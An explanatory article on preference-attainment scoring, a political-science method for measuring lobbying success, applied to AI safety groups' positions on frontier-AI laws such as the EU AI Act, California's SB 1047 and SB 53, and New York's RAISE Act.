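# Scoring how far AI legislation meets the stated positions of AI safety groups

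## What preference-attainment scoring measures

Preference attainment is the degree to which a policy outcome matches what an actor wanted. Political scientists use it to study lobbying by measuring the distance between what an organisation asked a legislature to do and what the final law requires. *How To Measure Interest Group Influence*, a study of how Italy's professional associations fought a liberalisation policy in 2006, describes this as the mainstream approach in research on interest groups.

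AI laws are a new set of cases for the method. Between 2024 and 2026, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois each adopted rules for the companies that train the most capable AI models. A handful of non-profit organisations worried about catastrophic risks from AI lobbied for such rules. A score can show fairly well whether these organisations got what they asked for, but it is much harder to show that their lobbying was the reason.

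### A rule half granted

Preference-attainment scoring measures how far a law meets a group's stated position. In an invented example, a state has no law on advanced AI, and a safety group asks the legislature to make every large AI developer publish a plan for preventing catastrophes and pay an outside auditor to check each year that the company follows it. The legislature passes a law that requires the plan but not the auditor, so the group gets part of what it asked for.

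An analyst first splits the request into issues. An issue is a specific question in a bill, such as whether the law requires audits, on which the analyst can place actors along a single scale. The invented bill has two issues, publication of the plan and audits. For each, the analyst marks the group's stated position (what it publicly asked for), the outcome (where the final legal text falls on the scale) and the reversion point (where the law would stand if the legislature had agreed on nothing, which here means no duty at all). The attainment score is the group's distance to the reversion point minus its distance to the outcome, so it is positive when the law moved towards the group. The score is positive for publication, because the outcome matches the group's position, and zero for audits, because the outcome matches the reversion point.

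How much a group gained depends on the starting point for the comparison. Suppose the sponsor introduced the bill with both duties in it, and industry lobbyists then persuaded a committee to strike the audit. Some analysts would measure from the introduced bill instead of from the reversion point. A draft or offer used this way is called a baseline text. It is correct to say either that the group gained nothing and lost the audit, measured from the introduced bill, or that it gained the plan and lost nothing, measured from the absence of any law.

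Suppose a group's staff privately favoured a licensing system, under which no company could train a large model without permission, and asked for audits only because they thought licensing had no chance. Their ideal point, the place on the scale where they would most like the law to be, then lies beyond their stated position, and a score based on public documents rates the result higher than the staff would. Conversely, a group that wants change may exaggerate its opening demand so that it can bargain down, as *How To Measure Interest Group Influence* warns. A deal that satisfies the group then looks like a partial defeat.

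"Outcome" has a narrow meaning in this literature. In *Measuring lobbying success spatially*, Bernhagen, Dür and Marshall (2014) use it for the policy that the decision-making process produces, not the policy's effects on society once implemented. A law that granted everything a group asked for but that no agency ever enforced would still count as full attainment.

### Success and influence

The score measures lobbying success, which means getting an outcome close to one's position, whatever caused it. Influence is success caused by the actor's own actions or properties. The definition includes properties because a large employer can sway officials who fear losing its investment, even without lobbying them. Luck is success the actor would have had without doing anything. If the governor of the invented state had promised a publication rule before the safety group opened its office, the group's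 score would be the same, but it would have had no influence on that issue.

The best-known European study of lobbying success, *Interest group success in the European Union* (Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall, 2015), shows how much the two can differ. It covers the positions of 1,043 non-state actors on 112 controversial issues in 70 legislative proposals that the European Commission introduced between 2008 and 2010. It counts an actor as gaining if a decision brings policy closer to the actor's ideal point than policy would have been without the decision. The study found that new legislation tended to move policy towards citizen groups and away from business.

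Dür and colleagues found that citizen groups did better than business in Brussels, but they do not conclude that citizen groups lobbied better. They describe their measure as one of success and accept that they cannot rule out luck. Much of their explanation concerns the Commission, which has its own reasons to propose new regulation, since regulating is the main way it can expand its role. Citizen groups usually want more regulation and businesses usually prefer the status quo, so the Commission, which drafts the proposals, is often on the citizen groups' side from the start. AI safety groups also ask for new rules, so a good score for one of them in Brussels would not by itself show that its lobbying worked.

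Researchers cannot measure influence directly. According to Bernhagen and colleagues, they have to infer it, either by matching an actor's success to its resources and strategies or by comparing the actual outcome with what would have happened had the actor behaved differently. Few studies have managed that comparison. Animal Ask, an organisation that studies which lobbying campaigns animal advocates should run, searched the academic literature for estimates of how much lobbying adds to a proposal's baseline chance of success. It found only one study that isolated the effect, on one policy issue in one setting. It recommended against using published estimates to model the effects of lobbying, even though it had wanted them for its own planning.

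### Three ways of measuring influence

Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, sorted the existing research into three methods: process-tracing, attributed influence and preference attainment. All three face the same difficulties. Groups work through several channels: they talk to officials, campaign in public and help to choose who holds office, and businesses can also influence governments through their investment decisions. Opponents also lobby, so a group that seems to have achieved nothing may have prevented something worse. Groups can also act before a bill exists or after it has passed. In April 2026, nearly two years after the EU enacted its AI Act, Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, was still presenting the Future of Life Institute's views on how the Commission should carry out the Act.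 A score that covers only the text of the Act misses anything such work achieves.

In process-tracing, the researcher reconstructs the chain of events that leads from a group's activity to a decision. She looks at what the group wanted, whom it met, how officials responded, how far the result reflects the group's ideas and whether the group said it was satisfied. The method's main strength is depth, since a researcher studying one or a few decisions can learn enough to weigh rival explanations and can press the people she interviews. Its main weakness is that the chain nearly always has gaps. Lobbying behind closed doors leaves little trace, and a strict researcher who cannot find a link will report no influence. Interviews might fill the gaps, but lobbyists claim credit and officials deny having felt any pressure.

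Process-tracing also lacks a yardstick for measuring influence. Dür gives the example of an oil companies' forum that vehemently opposed a European compensation fund for oil pollution. The forum prevented the fund and moved decisions to the international level, as it had wanted. The case study nevertheless concludes that the forum was not particularly influential, because it had affected only technical questions. Dür replies that a group that achieves its aims arguably deserves to count as highly influential.

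Researchers who study attributed influence survey groups about their own influence or that of their rivals, or they survey expert observers. This is the easiest of the methods, and a well-informed respondent will take every channel of influence into account at once. But the answers record perceptions. An association may exaggerate its influence to impress its members or play it down to avoid provoking opponents. In European trade policy, non-governmental organisations and business lobbyists each complained about the other's power. Animal Ask cites research in which lobbyists rated their own success higher than objective data supported.

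Preference attainment compares the outcome with the actors' ideal points, without tracing how the decision was made. Its main strength is that it should capture influence whether a group exercised it in a public hearing, in a private meeting or through an official's fear of upsetting an industry. The analyst can also cover many issues, so individual coding errors may cancel out and yes-or-no scores on each issue add up to a graded measure. The main weakness is that a law can match a group's wishes for many reasons besides the group's influence. Public opinion may have favoured the rule anyway, or a stronger ally may have secured it. Even where the influence is real, the score doesn't show how the group exercised it.

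Dür concludes that process-tracing is likely to underestimate influence and preference attainment to overestimate it. A researcher using process-tracing credits only the influence she can document, while one scoring attainment without further checks credits every agreement between a group and a law. Dür suggests combining the methods so that their biases may correct each other. He also notes exceptions in which an attainment score can be too low. This can happen if a group's supporters helped elect officials who already shared its views, leaving lobbying nothing to change, or if the group spent its effort preventing a worse outcome. A safety group's score therefore usually, though not always, overstates its influence.

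### The groups

An AI safety group, for scoring purposes, is a non-profit organisation that lobbies mainly to reduce severe or catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Five organisations are the main candidates:

- The Future of Life Institute, an independent non-profit that, in Uuk's description, aims to reduce large-scale risks and steer transformative technologies to benefit humanity, with a particular focus on AI.
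- The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance and has been active on the EU's rules.
- The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit.
- Encode, a youth-led advocacy group that formerly went by the name Encode Justice.
- The Secure AI Project, an American non-profit that promotes state legislation on the most capable models.

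Someone else could draw up this list differently, which would change the scores. The word "mainly" is the hardest part to apply. The Future of Life Institute's *About us* page, on its AI Act website, lists its two priorities for Europe as promoting the beneficial development of AI and regulating lethal autonomous weapons. A coder could reasonably ask whether an organisation with an arms-control programme belongs on the list. In *EU-KI-Gesetz* (2024), the entry on the Act in Germany's federal lobby register (Lobbyregister), the institute gave its aim as the regulation of general-purpose AI models. That aim is enough to place the institute on the list, but it is too general to score, since almost any rule on such models would satisfy it.

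*SB 1047 our side of the story*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post sympathetic to California's SB 1047, names three co-sponsors of the bill: the Center for AI Safety, Encode Justice and Economic Security Project Action. This last group works mainly on economic policy, so the definition excludes it, although it backed the same bill. The American Prospect, a magazine, lists Economic Security Project Action as Economic Security California and names the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm instead of the center itself. A coder who treated each name as a separate group could count one position twice.

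Legal form does not distinguish AI safety groups from other groups. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) lists prominent supporters and opponents of SB 1047 and gives the label "AI Non-Profit" to both the Center for AI Safety, which supported the bill, and the AI Alliance, an association launched by IBM and Meta, which opposed it. An average score for "non-profits" would therefore combine supporters and opponents. The list also places OpenAI among the supporters, although the company publicly opposed the bill in August 2024, so scorers need to check listed positions against each actor's own statements.

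### The laws

The scores cover five legislative texts. One is the EU AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and include the models behind chatbots. The other four are American state bills, three of which became law.

| Text | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose model chapter | Enacted June 2024 | Law |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | Never became law |
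| California SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | Law |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025; final text March 2026 | Law |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026 | Law |

The vetoed bill still has an outcome that an analyst can score, because a veto leaves the law at its reversion point.

These texts are mostly about frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, but each law defines them differently. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, found that American bills tend to set a high threshold for training computation, along with thresholds for cost or revenue. The EU's computation threshold is lower, and its regulators can also designate smaller models. CSIS also found that the most demanding American bills failed, while more modest ones, close to what companies already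 did, became law. A group that asked for little could therefore score higher on the laws that passed than a group that asked for much and worked just as hard.

### What researchers have scored so far

No published study appears to score AI safety groups' positions against the outcomes of these laws. Several come close.

Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2024), in *AI regulation in the European Union*, analysed 505 submissions to the consultation that the European Commission held in 2020, before it proposed the AI Act. On a five-point scale of how demanding the rules should be, their model puts business actors at 4.18 and non-governmental organisations at 4.72. These scores measure what each group wanted, not whether it got it. The average for non-governmental organisations would also hide the position of an individual AI safety group, and it is so close to the top of the scale that there is little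 room to distinguish one organisation from another.

Two master's theses supply part of what is missing. In *Language at the Heart of Lobbying Dynamics*, Loehr (2022) used computer-assisted text analysis to estimate how successfully interest groups had shaped the AI Act through the public consultation. The smaller coalition of civil society groups did better than Loehr had expected. But the thesis was written before legislators agreed on the chapter on general-purpose AI.

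*What Survives Legalisation* (Lake, 2026) compared 326 position papers from the 2020 consultation with the Act as adopted. A rule-based program sorted sentences by theme, a clustering method grouped the papers into six coalitions, and a similarity measure compared each coalition's emphasis with the Act's. Claims about regulatory design, oversight and administrative responsibility survived more visibly than broad ethical or strategic claims. Lake declines to name winners and attributes the pattern to what legal drafting can accommodate. The study compares how much weight texts give to each theme, so it does not place any group on a scale for a particular provision. The position papers also predate ChatGPT by two years, and CSIS recounts that the EU rushed to fit generative models into the Act after ChatGPT arrived.

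Unlike preference-attainment scoring, *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) rates laws and proposals without reference to what any group wanted. It gives numerical ratings to SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, among others. Research on AI lobbying has also looked at companies. A project described in the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* searched news articles for signs of corporate capture, in which regulation comes to serve the companies it governs, and identified 27 patterns.

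The most similar technique comes from outside AI law. *DOCKET* (2026) used language models to code what happened to public comments on proposed US regulations. Agencies agreed with 25% of the comments they responded to, partly agreed with 11% and disagreed with 35%. The models also compared comments with the final rules and sorted the pairs into "directly taken up", "responsive", "topic only" and "opposed". *DOCKET* presents the results as evidence that comments have impact. The agreement rate alone cannot show that, because an agency may agree with a comment that repeats what it already planned to do. Wording that passes from a comment into the final rule is better evidence, though a coder would still have to check that the agency had no other source for it.

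The scores below, like any score for an AI safety group on these five texts, are therefore illustrative codings, not published findings. A score can be no better than the reasons given for its codes.

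## From positions and outcomes to a score

To score a group on one issue, an analyst needs three numbers on a common scale: the group's position (x), the reversion point (RP) and the outcome (O). Most of the judgement goes into placing these numbers on the scale, and the arithmetic after that is short.

### Building a scale for one issue

Dür and colleagues built their scales as part of INTEREURO, a research project on interest groups in the EU. They interviewed the European Commission officials who had handled each proposal. Most of the proposals had drawn some press coverage. Each official named up to three issues on which stakeholders had disagreed and, for each issue, picked the two lobbying organisations that stood furthest apart. The researchers put one at 0 and the other at 100, and the official placed the remaining lobbyists between them.

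The official then placed the Commission, the majorities in the Council and the European Parliament, and any member state with a clear position. After these, the official placed the outcome and then the reversion point, which is nearly always the existing law. An exception is when the existing law is about to expire, because a failure to agree would then leave no law in place.

One of the issues was how quiet car tyres should be. Tyre and car manufacturers opposed any tightening of the existing noise targets, so they stood at 0. Environmental groups wanted a limit of 71 decibels for every type of passenger car tyre, so they stood at 100. Without a new law the old targets would have stayed in force, so the reversion point was also 0. The adopted law set limits of 70 to 74 decibels, depending on the width of the tyre. The official judged this to be three quarters of the way towards the environmental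 groups' position, so O = 75.

That 75 is an official's opinion, not a calculation from the decibel limits, and another official might have said 65 or 85. The researchers did check one part of what the officials told them. The Commission had held formal consultations on about half of the proposals, and two coders independently used the written submissions to place 251 positions on a three-point scale of low, middle and high. A third coder settled the few disagreements. The coders could not find the issue that the official had described in only 12 submissions. Agreement between the documents and the officials was high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

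The check covered the lobbyists' positions. The article reports no similar check of the outcomes or the reversion points, each of which is normally based on one official's account. The position, x, is therefore the best supported of the three numbers that go into a score.

### Turning the placements into a score

The simplest method uses no scale. The coder records yes or no for whether the outcome reflects what the group wanted. Dür describes a study by Christine Mahoney that did this for 26 EU issues. It is hard to decide how much of a group's request must be met to count as a yes. The environmental groups asked for a limit of 71 decibels on all car tyres and got a limit that strict on only some of them, which could be recorded as a yes or a no depending on how lenient the coder is.

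With a scale, the analyst can measure the distance between position and outcome, |x − O|, where a smaller number means more success. The environmental groups ended up 25 points from what they wanted and the manufacturers 75. But this measure ignores the starting point. Dür and colleagues give an invented example in which actor A wants 20, actor B wants 50 and the outcome is 35. Both are 15 points away, so they look equally successful. But if the reversion point was 20, A already had what it wanted and lost some of it, while B got half of the change it wanted.

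The attainment score takes the starting point into account:

s = |x − RP| − |x − O|

A scores |20 − 20| − |20 − 35| = 0 − 15 = −15, and B scores |50 − 20| − |50 − 35| = 30 − 15 = +15. On tyre noise, the environmental groups score 100 − 25 = +75 and the manufacturers score 0 − 75 = −75. Scores run from −100 to +100. The formula assumes that every actor has one favourite point on the scale and dislikes an overshoot as much as a shortfall of the same size.

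Some analysts would rather know what share of its request a group obtained. Dividing by the distance the group wanted the law to move gives a fractional score:

s / |x − RP|

B scores 15/30, or 0.5, and the environmental groups score 0.75. A and the manufacturers have no score, because their distance to the reversion point is zero and the formula divides by that distance. The formula can also produce extreme scores for positions close to the reversion point. For example, a firm that wants a very slight change (x = 10, with RP = 0) and gets a law at 100 scores −8, which would dominate any average that included it.

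*Quantifying influence in complex decision making by means of paired comparisons* (Verschuren and Arts, 2005) instead compares actors two at a time. In each pair, the actor whose position is closer to the outcome gets 1 point and the other gets 0, so actor i beats actor j if |xᵢ − O| < |xⱼ − O|. A tie gives each half a point. The analyst is then supposed to remove any success that came from a powerful ally or an outside event and add up each actor's remaining points.

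The 2008 review by Dür appears to print this rule with the inequality reversed, so anyone who takes the rule from there should turn it round. As printed, the rule gives the point to the actor farther from the outcome, but the surrounding text describes the method as determining whose preference was closer to the final decision. Dür also objects that the method is unfair to actors with extreme preferences, which makes sense only if the closer actor gets the point. Dür and colleagues later cite Verschuren and Arts for the idea that an actor is more successful the closer it is to the outcome.

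Paired comparison is also laborious when there are many actors. The analyst has to judge the effect of allies and outside events in each pair, and n actors form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. An average INTEREURO issue had nine lobbying organisations, which makes 36 pairs, and the busiest had 28, which makes 378.

The tyre case shows how far the measures can diverge. Motoring associations held a middle position, and Dür and colleagues say the outcome fell midway between that position and the environmental groups' position, which implies that the associations were at about 50.

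| Actor | Position | Distance to outcome | Attainment score | Fractional score | Paired points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental groups | 100 | 25 | +75 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Motoring associations | 50 | 25 | +25 | 0.50 | 1.5 |
| Tyre and car manufacturers | 0 | 75 | −75 | none | 0 |

The motoring associations did as well as the environmental groups when measured by distance and by paired comparison. Their attainment score was a third as high, because the law started closer to their position and then went past what they had asked for.

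*Measuring lobbying success spatially* compared several spatial measures on simulated data and on the INTEREURO interviews. Taking the reversion point into account changed the assessment of who had succeeded. The method of doing so mattered less, and the authors call the findings "largely similar". For example, squared and unsquared distances gave almost the same results, with a correlation of 0.97.

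One of the measures, relative improvement, can be calculated as a difference or as a fraction, and according to a footnote the two versions correlated at only 0.54. They therefore share less than a third of their variance and will often rank two organisations in a different order. The general findings of a large study, such as which type of group does better, may well be the same with either version. The score of a single organisation is much less reliable, and a study of AI safety groups has only a handful of organisations to score.

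### Two consequences of the formula

Vannoni (2016), in *Studying Preference Attainment using Spatial Models*, complained that researchers had settled on preference attainment without discussing what it does and does not do. Some of this can be worked out with algebra alone.

Take a group that wants more regulation than exists, and a law that goes part of the way. The outcome then lies between the reversion point and the group's position, so RP < O < x, and the absolute values can be dropped:

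s = (x − RP) − (x − O) = O − RP

The group's position cancels out, so its score is just the distance the law moved. If a law moves from 0 to 50, a group that asked for 60 and a group that asked for 100 both score +50. Moderates and radicals on the same side get the same score as long as the law stops short of both their positions.

Whether this is a fault depends on what the analyst wants to know. The two groups gained equally in the sense that they got the same law. But the moderate group got five sixths of what it asked for and the radical group got half, and only the fractional score (0.83 against 0.5) reflects this difference. The attainment score, however, is hard to manipulate. If a group inflates its demand as a bargaining tactic, its attainment score doesn't change, because x drops out, but its fractional score falls.

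The tie ends once the law goes beyond a group's position. A group that asked for 40 and got 50 scores 40 − 10 = +30, and every further point of regulation lowers its score by a point.

Now take a group that wants the law left alone, so that x = RP. The first distance in the formula is zero:

s = 0 − |RP − O| = −|O − RP|

This can never be more than zero, because the best possible result for such a group is that nothing changes, which scores 0. More generally, no actor can gain or lose more than the distance the law moved, so when the law does not move, everybody scores 0. *Measuring lobbying success spatially* counts 18 cases in the INTEREURO data in which the outcome equalled the reversion point. In those cases, any firm that wanted no change got everything it wanted, but it has the same score as a group that wanted sweeping change and got none.

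California's SB 1047 is a case of this kind. The governor vetoed it, so the co-sponsors, who lost, and the companies that opposed the bill all score 0. A comparison of safety groups and frontier developers on that bill would therefore show no difference.

Changing the baseline moves this ceiling but doesn't remove it. Dür describes work by Gerald Schneider and Konstantin Baltz on 15 Commission proposals, which measured from the lead ministry's initial position in each country to the final national position. The formula is otherwise the same. A group that had the ministry on its side from the start could not score a gain, however it got that support.

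Dür and colleagues tried out an alternative that gives some credit for ending up close to the outcome:

(|x − RP| − |x − O| + 100) / (|x − O| + 100)

This score runs from 0 to 2. If the law stays at 0, a firm that wanted 0 gets 100/100 = 1, and a group that wanted 100 gets 100/200 = 0.5, so successful blocking now earns credit. Moderates and radicals also get different scores for the same change. If the law moves from 0 to 50, a group that asked for 50 gets 1.5 and one that asked for 100 gets 1. But the score is hard to interpret. An attainment score of 50 means that the law moved 50 points in the group's favour, while a 1.5 has no such simple meaning.

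### How business came to lose in Brussels

The finding that citizen groups do better than business in the EU is based on the attainment score, so the ceiling on scores for groups that defend existing law is directly relevant to it.

The study counts an organisation once for each issue on which it appears, so its 1,043 actors represent 461 organisations. Some were active on several issues, and one on 16. Business made up 63% of the appearances. Dür and colleagues could score only 925 appearances because the others lacked data on outcomes or reversion points.

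Citizen groups had a mean score of 25.16 and business actors a mean of −1.82. The 27-point gap is a little more than half a standard deviation. The researchers also sorted the scores into wins and losses, ignoring changes of five points or fewer in case the distances were not comparable across issues. Among citizen groups, 65% won and 12% lost; among business actors, 39% won and 44% lost.

Business was still about 20 points behind in a regression that controlled for the group's technical knowledge, the number of allies, press coverage and the distance from the Commission's position, among other things. The gap hardly changed after adding the positions of the Council and the Parliament, or after splitting business into individual firms and trade associations.

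But 228 business actors (36%) had the reversion point as their ideal point, so they could not have scored above zero. The article gives no separate mean for these actors, but two hypothetical values show how much they could affect the comparison with citizen groups. If they lost 25 points on average, the other 64% of business actors must have averaged about +11 to produce the overall mean of −1.82, and the gap with citizen groups shrinks by half. If they lost 50 points on average, the others averaged about +25 and the gap disappears. A loss of that size is quite possible, because the median outcome in the study was 50 and the reversion point was 0 for nearly all of these actors.

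Dür and colleagues anticipated the objection and report in an endnote that their findings do not change if they drop every actor whose ideal point equals the reversion point. This is evidence against the idea that the ceiling explains everything, but it is weaker than it sounds. They do not say how large the gap was after dropping those actors. The ceiling also limits the remaining actors, because no actor's score can exceed its distance from the reversion point. A firm that wants a very mild rule, at 5 on the scale, stays in the analysis but can gain 5 points at most.

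The score and simple distance from the outcome can rank the same actors differently. The median reversion point was 0, the median business position 27, the median outcome 50 and the median citizen group position 100. A business actor at 27 is 27 points from the reversion point and 23 from the outcome, so it scores 27 − 23 = +4. A citizen group at 100 is 100 points from the reversion point and 50 from the outcome, so it scores 100 − 50 = +50. The citizen group has the higher score because the law moved a long way towards its position, but business did better by simple distance because the law still finished closer to the business position.

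On the alternative measure, which gives credit for closeness, the business disadvantage in the regression is 0.10, or a fifth of the measure's standard deviation of 0.50. On the ordinary attainment score, it is about two fifths of a standard deviation. This comparison is rough, but it suggests that around half of the disadvantage depends on how the formula treats actors who start near existing law.

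Other signs suggest that business sometimes lost for political reasons and not arithmetical ones. On issues where the Parliament was only consulted, the mean was 23.59 for business and 14.05 for citizen groups, which reverses the ranking. Where the Parliament was a full co-legislator, the mean was −2.64 for business and 30.78 for citizen groups. The formula was the same in both settings, but business may have wanted different things in each. If it asked for new rules more often under consultation, the ceiling would have limited its scores less there.

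Business also did better on the 39 issues where no citizen group lobbied, averaging +7.74. Dür and colleagues contrast this with −7.31 "for the full sample", but their own table gives −1.82 for the full sample. The −7.31 is probably the mean for the issues where citizen groups did lobby. They take this difference as a sign that citizen groups' lobbying offsets that of business. It could equally be that citizen groups lobby where the Commission is proposing strict rules, and that business would have lost on those issues anyway.

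AI safety groups, by contrast, ask for duties that do not yet exist, so their position is at the opposite end of the scale from the reversion point. When RP = 0 and x = 100, the score is O, which cannot be negative. A company at 0 on the same issue scores −O. Under any new AI law, the safety group will therefore appear to win and the company to lose by the same amount, even if the company wrote most of the text and is content with it. Comparing the two scores shows only that the law moved. The useful comparisons are between issues, laws, and groups that asked for different things.

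### The coding rule for AI laws

A scale with a hundred points would suggest a precision that nobody can have when reading a statute. The worked scores for AI laws use three values on each issue:

- 0 is existing law, which on these issues nearly always means no specific duty.
- 50 is a weaker form of the demand: a duty of the same kind that lacks something important in it.
- 100 is the full demand.

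For audits, a law might score 100 if it required an outside auditor to check every year whether the company follows its safety plan. It would score 50 if it let the company's own staff do the yearly check, or if it required an outside check only once.

A three-value scale is not much less precise than what INTEREURO achieved. Its researchers checked the officials' placements using three values, and the two sources agreed closely. It is unknown how closely they would have agreed on finer distinctions, such as 60 versus 75.

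The anchors stay fixed across laws, so an audit demand that counts as 100 in California also counts as 100 in New York, Illinois and Brussels. This departs from Dür and colleagues, who put the two most divergent actors on each issue at 0 and 100, which makes the ends of the scale depend on which actors took part. Suppose that, under their method, a safety group asks for audits in one state, gets them in full and scores 100. In the next state, a more radical organisation demands a licence for every large model, and the official places audits at 60 on the longer scale. The safety group again gets its audits in full but now scores 60. Comparing the two scores would not show whether the group had done better in one state than in the other.

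With fixed anchors, the reversion point can also be something other than 0. If a state already required internal audits when legislators took up a new bill, the reversion point on audits would be 50, and a safety group could end up worse off if the bill repealed that requirement. A baseline text that already contained some form of the requirement would raise the starting point in the same way.

With the reversion point at 0, only six results are possible:

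| The group asked for | Law has no duty (0) | Law has the weaker form (50) | Law has the full form (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full form (100) | 0 | +50 | +100 |
| The weaker form (50) | 0 | +50 | 0 |

The choice of measure no longer matters much for a group that asked for the full form. Its attainment score is O, its fractional score is O/100 and its distance from the outcome is 100 − O, so all three rank the laws in the same order. Only the codes are then worth arguing about, so each one needs a stated reason.

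In the bottom right-hand cell, a group that asked for the weaker form and got the full one scores 0, as if the legislature had done nothing, because the formula counts an overshoot as a loss. This is probably wrong for a safety group that asked for internal audits because it thought outside ones had no chance, though it is reasonable for a car club that wanted moderately quiet tyres. Such a case should be marked with a note and left out of the average.

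A mean score doesn't show whether a law met some demands in full or all of them in part. In the invented state that adopted the safety plan and dropped the audit, the safety group scores 100 on one issue and 0 on the other, for a mean of 50. A law that granted half of each demand would also score 50. Averaging also treats the step from nothing to a weak duty as equal to the step from a weak duty to a strong one, and no evidence supports that. Any mean should therefore be accompanied by counts of the demands met in full, in part and not at all, which avoid both problems.

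An unweighted average can make a group look weak even if it succeeds on the issues it cares about. Dür imagines a group that succeeds on those issues, which make up 20% of the total, and fails on the other 80%. Weighting each issue by its importance to the group would address this, but the INTEREURO researchers decided against collecting the figures. *Measuring lobbying success spatially* explains that an outside expert can plausibly say what position a lobbyist took, but much less plausibly how much the lobbyist cared. The researchers also expected importance to vary little, since any group that officials remembered was likely to have had a major stake in the policy.

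The second reason does not apply well to AI safety groups, which commented on long bills and are very unlikely to have cared about every clause equally. The worked scores still give every issue the same weight because the first reason does apply. A reader who thinks audits matter three times as much as published plans can recalculate the scores with those weights.

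## Choosing the issues to score

A group's score for a whole law is an average over a list of issues chosen by the analyst. She decides which bills to include, which of their provisions to treat as issues, how finely to split each provision, and whether to give some issues more weight. Any of these decisions can change the average, even if she codes every outcome correctly.

### Which bills to include

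Laws that passed are the easiest to score because they have a final text and usually a good public record. But scoring only these laws favours groups that wanted new rules. Suppose a safety group backed five bills, with the same number of demands in each. One passed with every demand intact and the other four died in committee. The group scores 100 on the law that passed and 20 across all five bills.

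In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) tried to sample from all the issues Washington lobbyists were working on, including those Congress had ignored. Nobody keeps a list of these issues, so the researchers started with the reports that organisations must file when they lobby the federal government. They drew organisations at random, giving more active ones a higher chance of selection, and interviewed a staff lobbyist at each. They asked which federal issue the lobbyist had dealt with most recently, such as the subject of the last phone call.

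The resulting sample had 98 issues, from trade relations with China to the sale of bear organs. Six had no bill in Congress, 35 had no hearing, and only 51 reached a floor vote in either chamber. Over about four years, policy stayed the same on 58 issues, changed marginally on 13 and changed significantly on 27. Many earlier studies had looked only at issues that reached a floor vote. If all 40 changes had come on the 51 issues with a vote, such a study would have found change on 78% of issues instead of 41%. The share among those 51 was probably lower than 78%, since agencies made some of the changes by regulation.

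In *Lobbying Yields Nothing?*, Drutman (2010) called a 40% rate of policy change "an astonishing success rate", given how hard it is to get anything done in Washington. He was counting every change as a success for lobbyists, but many of them were defending existing policy and succeeded when nothing changed. His stronger point is that the result depends on how long the researchers tracked the issues. Policy had changed on 30 issues after two years and on 40 after four.

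A success can also disappear from the record if the analyst waits longer to score it. After the November 2000 election, the Clinton administration issued rules to protect workers from physical strain, as labour unions had urged for years. Congress revoked the rules soon after President Bush took office. An analyst who stopped at the end of 2000 would have recorded a large success for the unions that no longer existed a year later.

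For *Lobbying Success in the United States and the European Union* (2007), Mahoney interviewed 149 advocates in Washington and Brussels about a random sample of 47 issues. For the EU part, she asked randomly drawn advocates for their latest issue, which gave her 26 issues. This method stops researchers from picking well-known issues or issues whose outcome they already know. It works less well in Brussels because the EU, as Dür notes, had no compulsory register like the American one, and a sample from a voluntary register misses groups that lobby through their national governments.

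Mahoney also found that an issue's context explained lobbying success much better than differences between the two political systems did. If so, two analysts who score the same group on different issues should expect different results.

The INTEREURO researchers sampled proposals that the European Commission had already published, and found nearly the opposite of the American pattern. The defenders of existing law, mostly businesses, lost more often than they won. The sample may be part of the reason. Dür and colleagues argue that the Commission checks how much support a change has before proposing it, because a failed proposal damages its reputation. The proposals it publishes are therefore likely to change the law, and the sample leaves out any that businesses had persuaded it to drop before publication. The two political systems also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show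 how much of the contrast comes from sampling.

Asking lobbyists to name the issues misses some of them. Baumgartner and colleagues point out that their sample could not include hopeless causes, since no lobbyist would have been spending time on them. The list also reflects who can afford lobbyists. Corporations, trade associations and professional associations made up 74% of the organisations that named an issue, but only 48% of the interest groups that played a major part in the issues. The researchers found almost nothing on the list about the problems of poor Americans.

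A study can also follow one policy through every venue where it is decided. Varone, Ingold and Jourdain (2016), in *Defending the status quo across venues and coalitions*, traced California's rules on stem cell research through the legislature, a state agency, the courts and the ballot box, and identified 152 groups that had tried to influence the binding decisions. This design can catch a group that wins in the legislature and then loses in court, which a sample of bills cannot. However, studying a single policy cannot show how often that happens.

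### Demands that never reach a bill

*Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) criticized researchers for looking for power only where somebody was making a decision. Powerful people can also confine decisions to "safe" issues by shaping a community's values, institutions and procedures, so that threatening proposals never come up. Political scientists call this the second face of power, the first being influence over the decisions themselves.

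A sample of bills leaves out the second face of power, the ability to keep issues off the agenda. For AI safety groups, this omission usually raises the score. None of the five texts would pause the training of advanced models or require a company to obtain a licence before training one. A group that wanted both measures but asked a state only for published safety plans may score 100 on a law that contains a small part of its programme.

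The five texts do not cover the whole agenda. In September 2026, Sanders and Casar set out a federal bill in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* that would pause advanced AI development until a new agency had written rules and review procedures. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment. This requirement is close to a licensing system. The bill would also ban superintelligence permanently. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. An analyst who adds this bill to the sample has to list the pause and the approval requirement as issues, although neither has an outcome to score yet. Cappelletti reports that the bill is unlikely to pass Congress.

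Bills that sponsors drop before introducing them also distort the result. If a frontier developer persuades the only willing sponsor to drop a bill on audits, the company has won completely, but there is no bill number, vote or veto to show it. Leaving the bill out also makes the safety group look more successful than it was, because the group would have scored zero on every provision.

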